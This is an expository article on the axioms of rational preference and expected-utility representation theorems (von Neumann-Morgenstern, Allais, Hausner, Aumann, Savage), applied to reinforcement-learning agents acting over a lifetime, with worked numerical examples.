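# Axioms of Rational Preference and Expected Utility over an Agent's Whole Lifetime

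## What does it mean for an agent to have rational preferences over its lifetime?

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, or a computer program. The classical theory mostly concerns single choices, such as whether to accept a bet. Its central rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The rule rests on the axioms of rational preference, which are conditions on how an agent's choices fit together. An agent that meets all of them provably chooses as if it were following the rule.

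Most agents, such as a person or a robot that runs for years, make many choices, and each choice affects what the agent can do and learn later. If an agent's choices over its whole life are consistent with one another, what must the agent be like? For instance, must it have probabilistic beliefs about the world, or rank every life it might lead on a single scale?

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s began work towards an answer by treating probabilities as the odds at which a person would bet. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated axioms for choices between gambles with known probabilities. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) stated axioms for choices where the probabilities are not given. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) and *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement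 Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) extended this approach to agents that act many times and learn as they go.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

The usual model of a long run of choices comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base to recharge. After each action, the environment returns an observation, such as the battery's new charge level, and a reward. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

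In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. The environment therefore includes the robot's own motors and sensors as well as the office. It also includes whatever computes the reward, because the reward defines the robot's task.

A history is the full sequence of actions (a), observations (o) and rewards (r) that have passed between agent and environment, which Sunehag and Hutter write as a₀o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂…. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might reach. A policy for the can robot might begin "search; if the battery then reads low, recharge; if it reads high, search again", and it must also cover every later reading. Formally, an environment assigns a probability to each pair of observation and reward that could follow a given history and action. The environment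 is deterministic if, for every history and action, one pair has probability 1.

Sutton and Barto mostly work with Markov decision processes, a simpler kind of environment in which the agent's current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The policy can therefore depend on the current state alone. Sunehag and Hutter drop this assumption, so in their setting two moments that look identical may require different actions because of something that happened long before.

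### Return and value

The return is the sum of an agent's rewards. When a life has no fixed end, a plain sum causes trouble: an agent that gets 1 at every step and an agent that gets 2 at every step both end up with infinity, and the sum cannot rank them. The common remedy is a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward and G₀ is the return from the start. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward of 2 gives 20.

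An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes a good case to work by hand. An agent receives five rewards, −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, and γ is 0.5. It is easiest to start from the end, since the return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later:

- G₄ = 2
- G₃ = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4
- G₂ = 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8
- G₁ = 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6
- G₀ = −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2

Without discounting, the same five rewards add up to 12, and with γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, the return is −1. The discount factor is therefore part of the agent's goal, and two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors may rank the same two lives in opposite orders.

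Each history has its own return, and the agent does not know in advance which history it will get. The value of a policy, in a given environment and from a given history on, is therefore its expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the can robot has a low battery and only one step left. Searching finds a can with probability 0.8 and runs the battery flat with probability 0.2, so its value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. If waiting brings in a can with probability 0.1, its value is 0.1, and the robot should search. If the chance of a successful search were only 0.7, the value of searching would be −0.2, and the robot should wait.

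That calculation depends on the probabilities, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know the true ones. One of the main questions the axioms are meant to settle is whether the agent must still act as though it had some probabilities.

### Preferences, utility and representation theorems

The axioms start with an agent's choices, whereas a calculation of value starts with rewards and probabilities and ends with a choice. The axioms apply to a preference relation, which ranks options using statements of the form "A is at least as good as B". The options may be holidays, bets or whole policies. If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.

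Savage wanted to define an agent's preference between A and B by what it would do if it had to choose between them with nothing else on offer, and he objected to settling the matter by introspection. He also saw that this test can't by itself reveal indifference, because an indifferent agent still has to take one of the two. One could add a small bonus to either option and see whether the choice follows the bonus, but Savage conceded that the tester must then already know what counts as a small bonus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead think of preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Sunehag and Hutter are closer to Savage. Their decision maker is a set of acceptable bets, and it may be "a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules".

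A utility function assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get equal numbers. For a finite set of options, one exists exactly when the agent's ranking is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). One such function scores each option by the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A at least as good as every option counted in B's score, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better, its score is higher because it also counts A itself, which B's score does not. Conversely, any ranking that comes from a utility function is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is.

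This is a simple representation theorem, a proof that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a certain formula describes them. Representation theorems for expected utility have the same form but use more axioms and a more complex formula.

Choice under uncertainty requires more axioms because scores that record only the order of the options are not enough to guide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker most prefers to be dry with free hands, then dry but carrying an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The better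 choice changes even though the order doesn't, so the distances between the scores must be meaningful too.

Lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities, give numerical utilities a meaning. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the probability of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This method assumes that the person judges lotteries by their expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which axioms justify that assumption.

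This utility of 3/4 need not correspond to any feeling. Bentham and Mill used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists typically use it as a measure of preference. In that sense, Cardiff has a high utility because the person would choose it, so the utility does not explain the choice. The preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function in which the gift scores higher. The agent also need not think in numbers. Representation theorems, as Bradley puts it in *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, do not presuppose numerical beliefs and desires. They show when one can represent an agent as having them.

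Reward and utility are therefore different, though easily confused. The environment gives the agent a reward at each step, while an observer infers utility from the agent's choices. Researchers have connected the two from different starting points. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts with preferences over histories and examines when a reward function can express them. According to that paper, Sunehag and Hutter start with a given environment and rewards and ask which agents count as rational.

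### Rational in the sense of consistent

Sunehag and Hutter use "rationality" to mean internal consistency, and they attribute the same usage to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Savage. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, economics also relied on a notion of rationality as consistency in preferences throughout the twentieth century.

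Savage compared the axioms of rational preference to logic. Logic can show that a set of beliefs cannot all be true, though it does not determine which facts to believe. Savage wrote that when he caught himself preferring a first option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs. On reflection, at least one of the three preferences always went away. He admitted that he could not refute someone who would rather follow personal taste than somebody else's postulates.

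Consistency in this sense is a weak requirement, because an agent can meet it with foolish aims or false beliefs. A can-collecting robot that ranks a flat battery above a full one may be perfectly consistent, if it always ranks them that way. A gambler who is certain that a fair coin will land heads may be consistent too, if all of the gambler's bets reflect that certainty.

One worry is that the consistency axioms are so weak that nobody could violate them. Suppose someone picks Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. These choices seem to violate transitivity, but someone defending them can count "Cardiff when the alternative was Amsterdam" and "Cardiff when the alternative was Bangkok" as different options, which removes the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory discusses this worry and a possible remedy, which is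 to restrict the differences between outcomes that an agent may reasonably care about. Reinforcement learning has such a restriction built in. With the rewards fixed in advance, two histories with the same rewards at the same steps have the same return, whatever else distinguishes them. However, somebody has to choose the rewards, and the consistency axioms don't determine what they should be.

### Describing, advising and designing

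People have used the axioms in three ways, and evidence against one use may not count against the others. Psychologists and economists can use them to describe how people behave. Savage thought they were a crude theory for this purpose but workable in limited domains, and Sunehag and Hutter report that his theory has proved insufficient for describing human behaviour.

Savage was mainly interested in advice. He wanted the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency", and experiments do not seem to undermine this use, just as common mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. But Shafer (1986) concluded in *Savage Revisited* that Savage's case for the advice depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted. This objection has some force, since advice to make one's preferences consistent is of little use to a person who has no settled preferences. *Descriptive, Normative,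 and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (2011) separates two kinds of advice, one on how rational people should decide and the other on how to help ordinary people who want to decide that way but cannot carry out the procedure.

A designer of artificial agents has no existing habits to describe or correct. Sunehag and Hutter consider the theory better suited to advice and design than to describing people. For a designer, laboratory findings about human choice matter much less than whether a machine has the computing power to satisfy the axioms. It also matters whether satisfying them achieves the designer's goal. In Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 article, that goal is for the agent to get as much reward as possible in the environment it actually meets, whereas the axioms require only that the agent's choices be consistent with one another.

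## What do the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms assume, and what do they prove?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent that ranks lotteries with known probabilities, like a gambler at a fair roulette wheel. The outcomes can be anything the agent cares about, such as sums of money, holidays or whole histories. According to the theorem, the ranking obeys four axioms exactly when one can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers.

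### The four axioms

In symbols, p ≿ q means that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, p ≻ q means that p is strictly better, and p ~ q means that they are equally good. The mixture ap + (1 − a)r gives the agent lottery p with probability a and lottery r with probability 1 − a. The axioms apply to all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness: p ≿ q or q ≿ p. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
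- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when ap + (1 − a)r ≿ aq + (1 − a)r, for every a above 0 and up to 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Continuity: if p ≿ q ≿ r, there is some a from 0 to 1 for which ap + (1 − a)r ~ q. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.

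Even transitivity has critics. A buyer might prefer car A to car B for its speed, car C to car A for its safety, and car B to car C for its beauty, which makes the preferences cyclic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Broome's reply that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with. A buyer with cyclic preferences might also pay for a series of trades and end up with the car they started with.

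The usual argument for independence is that the prizes in a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but nobody receives two prizes from a single draw, so the prizes can't complement each other in that way. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until 1950, when "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive* persuaded him, as Fishburn and Wakker recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*.

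Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence as an axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms combine "utilities", which are best understood as classes of equally good lotteries. Combining these classes makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes the mixture's value, which is already a form of independence. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published it as an explicit condition in 1950.

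The notation also relies on the assumption that an agent treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a ticket with a 50% chance of a prize, the notation represents this as a 25% chance of the prize. An agent that enjoys the suspense of two draws, or that cannot multiply probabilities, may not see the two as equivalent. For that reason, Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, lists this "principle of compound lotteries" alongside the axioms.

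### Building utilities out of probabilities

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* starts with a finite set of outcomes. Completeness and transitivity imply that at least one outcome is best and at least one is worst. Independence implies that no lottery is better than the best outcome or worse than the worst one. If the best and worst outcomes are equally good, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and every outcome can have utility 0. The nontrivial case is when the best outcome is strictly better than the worst.

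If two lotteries can give only the best or the worst outcome, the agent must prefer the one with the higher chance of the best. For example, if the chances are 70% and 40%, both lotteries give the best outcome in 40% of cases and the worst in 30%. In the remaining 30%, the first lottery gives the best outcome and the second gives the worst. The agent prefers the best outcome to the worst, so independence requires it to prefer the first lottery. The same reasoning works for any two different probabilities.

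Continuity implies that, for every outcome x, some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as x. There is only one such mixture, because a higher chance of the best outcome always makes the mixture better. The utility of x, written u(x), is defined as the probability of the best outcome in that mixture, so the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

Now take any lottery p and replace each outcome with its matching mixture. By independence, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent. At the end, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the probability of the best one is

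U(p) = p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + …

where p(x₁) is the probability that p gives outcome x₁, and so on. This sum is the expected utility of p. Since the agent prefers higher chances of the best outcome, it prefers p to another lottery q exactly when U(p) is greater than U(q).

The converse, that any ranking by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. Such a ranking is complete and transitive, like any ranking that comes from a utility function. The expected utility of ap + (1 − a)r is aU(p) + (1 − a)U(r), so when two mixtures contain the same share of r, the r term cancels from the comparison, which gives independence. As a goes from 0 to 1, the expected utility moves smoothly from U(r) to U(p), which gives continuity. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) contains a computer-checked version of the proof.

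Dean's *Risk and Uncertainty* illustrates the replacement step with four prizes, but three are enough here. For the traveller described earlier, Bangkok is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose lottery p gives Cardiff with probability 0.2, Bangkok with 0.6 and Amsterdam with 0.2, while lottery q gives Cardiff with probability 0.6 and Amsterdam with 0.4. Replacing Bangkok in p moves 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 of probability to Cardiff and 0.15 to Amsterdam. Lottery p is therefore as good as a 0.65 chance of Cardiff and a 0.35 chance of Amsterdam, so the traveller must prefer it to q, even though q offers three times p's original chance of Cardiff.

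### What the numbers mean

Choosing 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. Suppose Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead. Bangkok must then get 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, because it is as good as its matching mixture. The expected utilities of p and q change from 0.65 and 0.6 to 3.6 and 3.4, so p's is still higher. In general, two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which is also how Fahrenheit relates to Celsius.

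Any other change alters some preferences between lotteries, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Squaring the original utilities leaves Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 but lowers Bangkok to 9/16. Lottery p then has an expected utility of 0.5375 and q has 0.6, so the preference reverses.

The gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on every permissible scale. But it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another, or to compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers could both be indifferent at 3/4 even if one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three.

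When the outcomes are sums of money, the curvature of the utility function expresses the agent's attitude to risk. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $50 on average. If utility is the square root of money, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as $25 for certain, so the agent would give up as much as $25 of the average to avoid the risk. If utility is the square of money, the gamble is as good as about $71 for certain, so the agent seeks risk. If utility is linear in money, the gamble is as good as $50 for certain, and the agent is risk-neutral. An agent that maximises expected return has linear utility over returns, so it is risk-neutral about them even if its designer is not.

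An agent may avoid a gamble because it cares less and less about each extra dollar or because it dislikes risk as such, and the curvature of its utility function doesn't distinguish between the two. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues against that axiom, warns that people often misread expected utility as an average of how much the agent values each outcome when it is certain. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is derived from choices between lotteries, so it already includes the agent's attitude to risk.

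### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais thought that some reasonable attitudes to risk fit no curve at all. His challenge, published in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), used prizes of 100 and 500 million francs, which later writers usually turn into 1 and 5 million of some other currency. One can lay out his options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

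| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, the certain million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, because D's chance of winning seems only slightly lower (10% rather than 11%) and its prize is much larger (5 million rather than 1 million).

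No utility function allows both choices. Preferring A to B requires

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m),

which contradicts the earlier result. If nothing has utility 0 and 5 million has utility 1, choosing A means that 1 million has a utility above 10/11, and choosing D means that it has a utility below 10/11. An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious and choose A and C, or bold and choose B and D. Making the curve steeper or flatter never produces A and D.

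Mongin shows that the conflict is with independence in particular. Let L be a lottery that gives 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Option A is an 11% chance of 1 million mixed with an 89% chance of 1 million, and B is an 11% chance of L mixed with the same 89% chance of 1 million. Options C and D are the same as A and B, except that the 89% part gives nothing. By independence, the 89% part is irrelevant, so both choices depend only on whether 1 million is better than L. This argument also uses the principle of compound lotteries, so an agent could in theory avoid the conflict by rejecting that principle instead of independence.

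### Mistake or good judgement?

The table gives a strong reason to call the pattern a mistake. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D, so the agent's choice matters only on tickets 1–11. On those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. It seems strange to switch from the safe option to the risky one because of a change to tickets on which the choice has no effect.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates independence will sometimes prefer not to receive information before choosing. That would be awkward for an agent that has to learn. An agent that violates independence may also abandon its own plan when Allais's choices unfold over time.

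Some people who break the axioms seem to regard it as an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked laboratory subjects which axioms they wanted to follow, gave them lottery choices that might conflict with those axioms, and then let them reconsider. Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified this experiment and found stronger resistance to the axioms. About 25% of participants made choices that clearly violated an axiom, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional. Those figures cover several axioms, so they don't show how many people would stand by Allais's pattern.

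Allais would not have accepted the word "mistake". Mongin argues that Allais meant his example as a claim about the "rational man", although later economists mostly treated it as evidence about how people behave. Allais thought that very prudent people, including some who knew probability theory well, would choose A and D.

His defenders say that A offers a guarantee, which no single ticket shows. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the certain million as a floor, which B gives up and which neither C nor D has. A related defence is that drawing ticket 1 would feel much worse after turning down a certain million than after turning down an 11% chance of it. If regret is the reason for his choices, one can describe the outcome of B on ticket 1 as "nothing, plus regret" and give it a lower utility than plain nothing. The pattern then fits expected utility, but only by the kind of redescription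 that can also excuse circular preferences.

Other theories keep the outcomes as they are and weaken independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome an option can have and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of that chance, and nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The values are then:

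- A: 0.5
- B: 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.495
- C: 0.11² × 0.5 ≈ 0.006
- D: 0.10² × 1 = 0.01

This agent chooses A and D, by a consistent rule.

The argument from the table persuades only someone who already values the prize on each ticket separately from the prizes on the others. Anyone who cares about the guarantee can reply that tickets 12–100 do matter, since they determine whether A provides one. The table is therefore better as an illustration of independence than as a proof that a rational agent must obey it. A designer who only wants a cautious machine can keep the axiom, because a curved utility function already produces caution. Giving up the axiom makes sense only if the machine should value guarantees for their own sake.

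### Without continuity: utilities in order of priority

Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of being killed by a car.

A theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 covers agents that do refuse such trades. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but perhaps not continuity, each outcome gets an ordered list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent takes the expected value of each entry for each lottery, then compares the resulting lists as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry that differs. This representation is called a lexicographic utility function. The preferences stay the same if one rescales the entries, adds constants to them, or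 adds any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. The last change has no effect because a later entry matters only when all the earlier ones tie, and then both lotteries gain the same amount.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition under which two entries are enough. Its "Safety First" axiom posits a disaster so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. This violates continuity. Suppose p and q are safe and p is better than q. Mixing p with any chance of disaster, however small, makes it worse than q, and with no chance of disaster p is still better than q, so no mixture of p and the disaster is exactly as good as q.

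If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, a safe outcome o has the utility (0, u(o)) and the disaster has (−1, 0). The average of the first entry is minus the probability of disaster, so the agent minimises that probability and uses ordinary expected utility only to choose between lotteries where it is equal. The agent would choose a lottery with expected utility (−0.0010, 5) over one with (−0.0011, 500).

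Shakerinava and colleagues also extend the result to sequences of events. They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which putting the same event in front of two possible futures doesn't change their ranking, unless the event is terminal and makes all futures equally good. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ then has the form

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that does the work of a discount factor. In a finite Markov decision process where the diagonal entries of every Γ(e) are below 1, some policy is optimal from every starting state, needs only the current state and never randomises. The same is true with ordinary rewards, but it can fail for an agent that maximises one quantity subject to a limit on another.

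Strict priority has a weakness, because exact ties are rare. If nearly every action carries a tiny, slightly different chance of disaster, the agent will spend its life reducing those chances and hardly ever consult its second entry. In 2024, H. Orri Stefánsson similarly criticized the theory's sensitivity to trivial differences, and its defenders have since replied. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

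### Without completeness: sets of utilities

Completeness is also doubtful, because a patient may have no settled preference between 20 more years at 70% quality of life and 15 more years at 90%. If preferences are choices, completeness holds automatically, since the patient must pick something. But if preferences are judgements, it isn't obvious that a rational agent must have one for every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists ask only that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other axioms.

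Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents with incomplete preferences. If such an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but two lotteries with different expected utilities may still be incomparable to the agent. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger form of continuity.

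A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under fairly general conditions on the prizes, such a set exists for any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. In this representation, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

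Suppose the traveller is unsure about Bangkok, and the set contains every utility function that assigns Amsterdam 0, Cardiff 1 and Bangkok a value from 0.6 to 0.8. Bangkok is better than a 50% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, because every function in the set assigns Bangkok more than 0.5. If the chance of Cardiff is 70%, Bangkok and the lottery are incomparable, because some functions assign Bangkok more than 0.7 and others assign it less. Incomparability differs from indifference. If the two were equally good, raising the chance of Cardiff to 71% would make the lottery better than Bangkok, but here they remain incomparable.

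The traveller still has to choose. A common minimum requirement is to reject any option if an alternative has higher expected utility on at least one utility function and no lower on the others. This allows both Bangkok and the 70% lottery. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the functions. Here that is the lottery, whose minimum is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for Bangkok. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rule as arguably much too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst case.

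## How does Savage derive probabilities as well as utilities?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries whose probabilities are given, but most choices don't come with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to today. The theorem starts from the probabilities that such judgements produce.

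Savage's postulates yield both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs probabilities to find utilities. Ramsey and de Finetti measured probabilities with bets, which Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare to sharing a cake by the rule "I cut, you choose". John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell at that price. John does best to name the price he considers fair, and if that is $25, his probability for the event is 0.25. But this assumes that John's utility is linear in money. If he has $100 and his utility is the square root of his wealth, he will pay at most about $21 for the ticket, even though his probability is still 0.25. To work out his probability from the price, we would first need to know his utilities.

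### States, consequences and acts

A state of the world, in Savage's theory, settles everything the agent is uncertain about. A consequence is anything that matters to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Sets of states are events. The walker with the umbrella, now without a forecast, faces this choice:

| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying an umbrella | dry, carrying an umbrella |
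| Leave it at home | wet | dry, hands free |

Taking the umbrella is a constant act because it has the same consequence in every state. Ranking constant acts also ranks their consequences. The agent must have preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including some that no agent could perform.

The uncertainty can also be about past events. Pawitan and Lee point out that the theory also applies to a horse race that has already finished, as long as the bettor doesn't know who won.

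### The sure-thing principle

Savage's first postulate, P1, is that preferences over acts are complete and transitive. His second, P2, is the sure-thing principle: states in which two acts agree do not affect their ranking. It plays the part that independence plays for lotteries. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with four bets on a race between three horses:

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
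|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′. If A or B wins, f pays the same as f′, and g pays the same as g′. An agent that prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′.

Savage's illustration was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy it. Pawitan and Lee observe that this example compares only two acts, so it fits the simpler principle of dominance better than it fits P2.

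Savage himself broke P2 when he first considered Allais's options, choosing A over B and D over C. He then switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Pawitan and Lee ask why he didn't switch from A to B instead, which would have satisfied P2 equally well.

The principle is plausible only if the agent's acts don't influence which state occurs. Suppose a smoker takes the states to be "I die young" and "I live to be old", and would enjoy smoking in both. Smoking then looks better whatever happens, but only because the table leaves out its effect on lifespan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage needs different states here, such as the ways the smoker's body might react to smoking. It objects that choosing suitable states already requires some of the agent's beliefs, which the theory was supposed to derive. The objection seems right, but the choice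 requires only the agent's beliefs about what its acts can influence. The theory can still derive how likely the agent thinks each state is. For an agent with a long life, whose every action may change what happens next, a suitable state must specify how the world would respond to anything the agent might do.

### The other five postulates

P2 also gives meaning to preferences "given" an event. The agent prefers one act to another given rain if it prefers the first after both are changed to have the same outcomes as each other whenever it doesn't rain. By P2, it doesn't matter which outcomes they share. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, which normally means that the agent is certain the event won't happen.

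- P3: Given any event that is not null, the agent ranks consequences in the same order as it does overall. If it prefers $100 to nothing, it also prefers $100 to nothing given rain.
- P4: The size of the prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. If it would rather stake $100 on rain than on horse A, it would also rather stake $200 on rain.
- P5: The agent strictly prefers some consequence to another. Otherwise, its bets would reveal nothing.
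- P6: If f is better than g, then for any consequence x one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing f or g to x on any one of them leaves f better than g.
- P7: If every consequence that g could have in an event is at least as good as f given that event, then g is at least as good as f given that event. The same holds with "at least as bad".

P6 serves as Savage's continuity axiom, so it too excludes a disaster so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. It also requires infinitely many states, so it is partly an assumption about the world as well as about the agent's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining a coin that one could toss any number of times. Ten tosses divide the states into 1,024 events, and further tosses divide them more finely.

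P7 matters for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It also makes P3 redundant, as Hartmann showed in 2020.

### From bets to probabilities

Suppose an agent would rather have a $100 bet on event E than the same bet on event F. Savage takes this to mean that the agent considers E more likely than F, and P4 ensures that changing the prize would not change the preference. The agent's preferences between bets therefore rank all events by likelihood.

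This ranking behaves much like a ranking by probability. P1 makes it complete and transitive, while P3 and P5 put the impossible event at the bottom and the certain event strictly above it. P2 makes it additive, meaning that if event D overlaps with neither E nor F, then E is at least as likely as F exactly when "E or D" is at least as likely as "F or D". This holds because the bets on "E or D" and "F or D" both pay if D happens. By P2, removing the prize for D from both bets leaves their ranking unchanged, and it turns them into bets on E and F.

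Ranking events by likelihood does not yet determine their probabilities. If the walker considers rain more likely than no rain, any probability of rain above 1/2 fits. P6 lets us divide the states into n equally likely events, for any n, so each has probability 1/n. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) describes the next step as counting how many of these n events it takes to cover another event. If it takes m, that event's probability is close to m/n.

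For example, suppose the walker considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. The walker would rather bet on rain than on any set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on any set of 615 than on rain. The probability of rain must then be between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. Twenty tosses give more than a million sequences and narrow the range to about a millionth. Only one number stays within the range however many tosses there are, and that number is the probability of rain.

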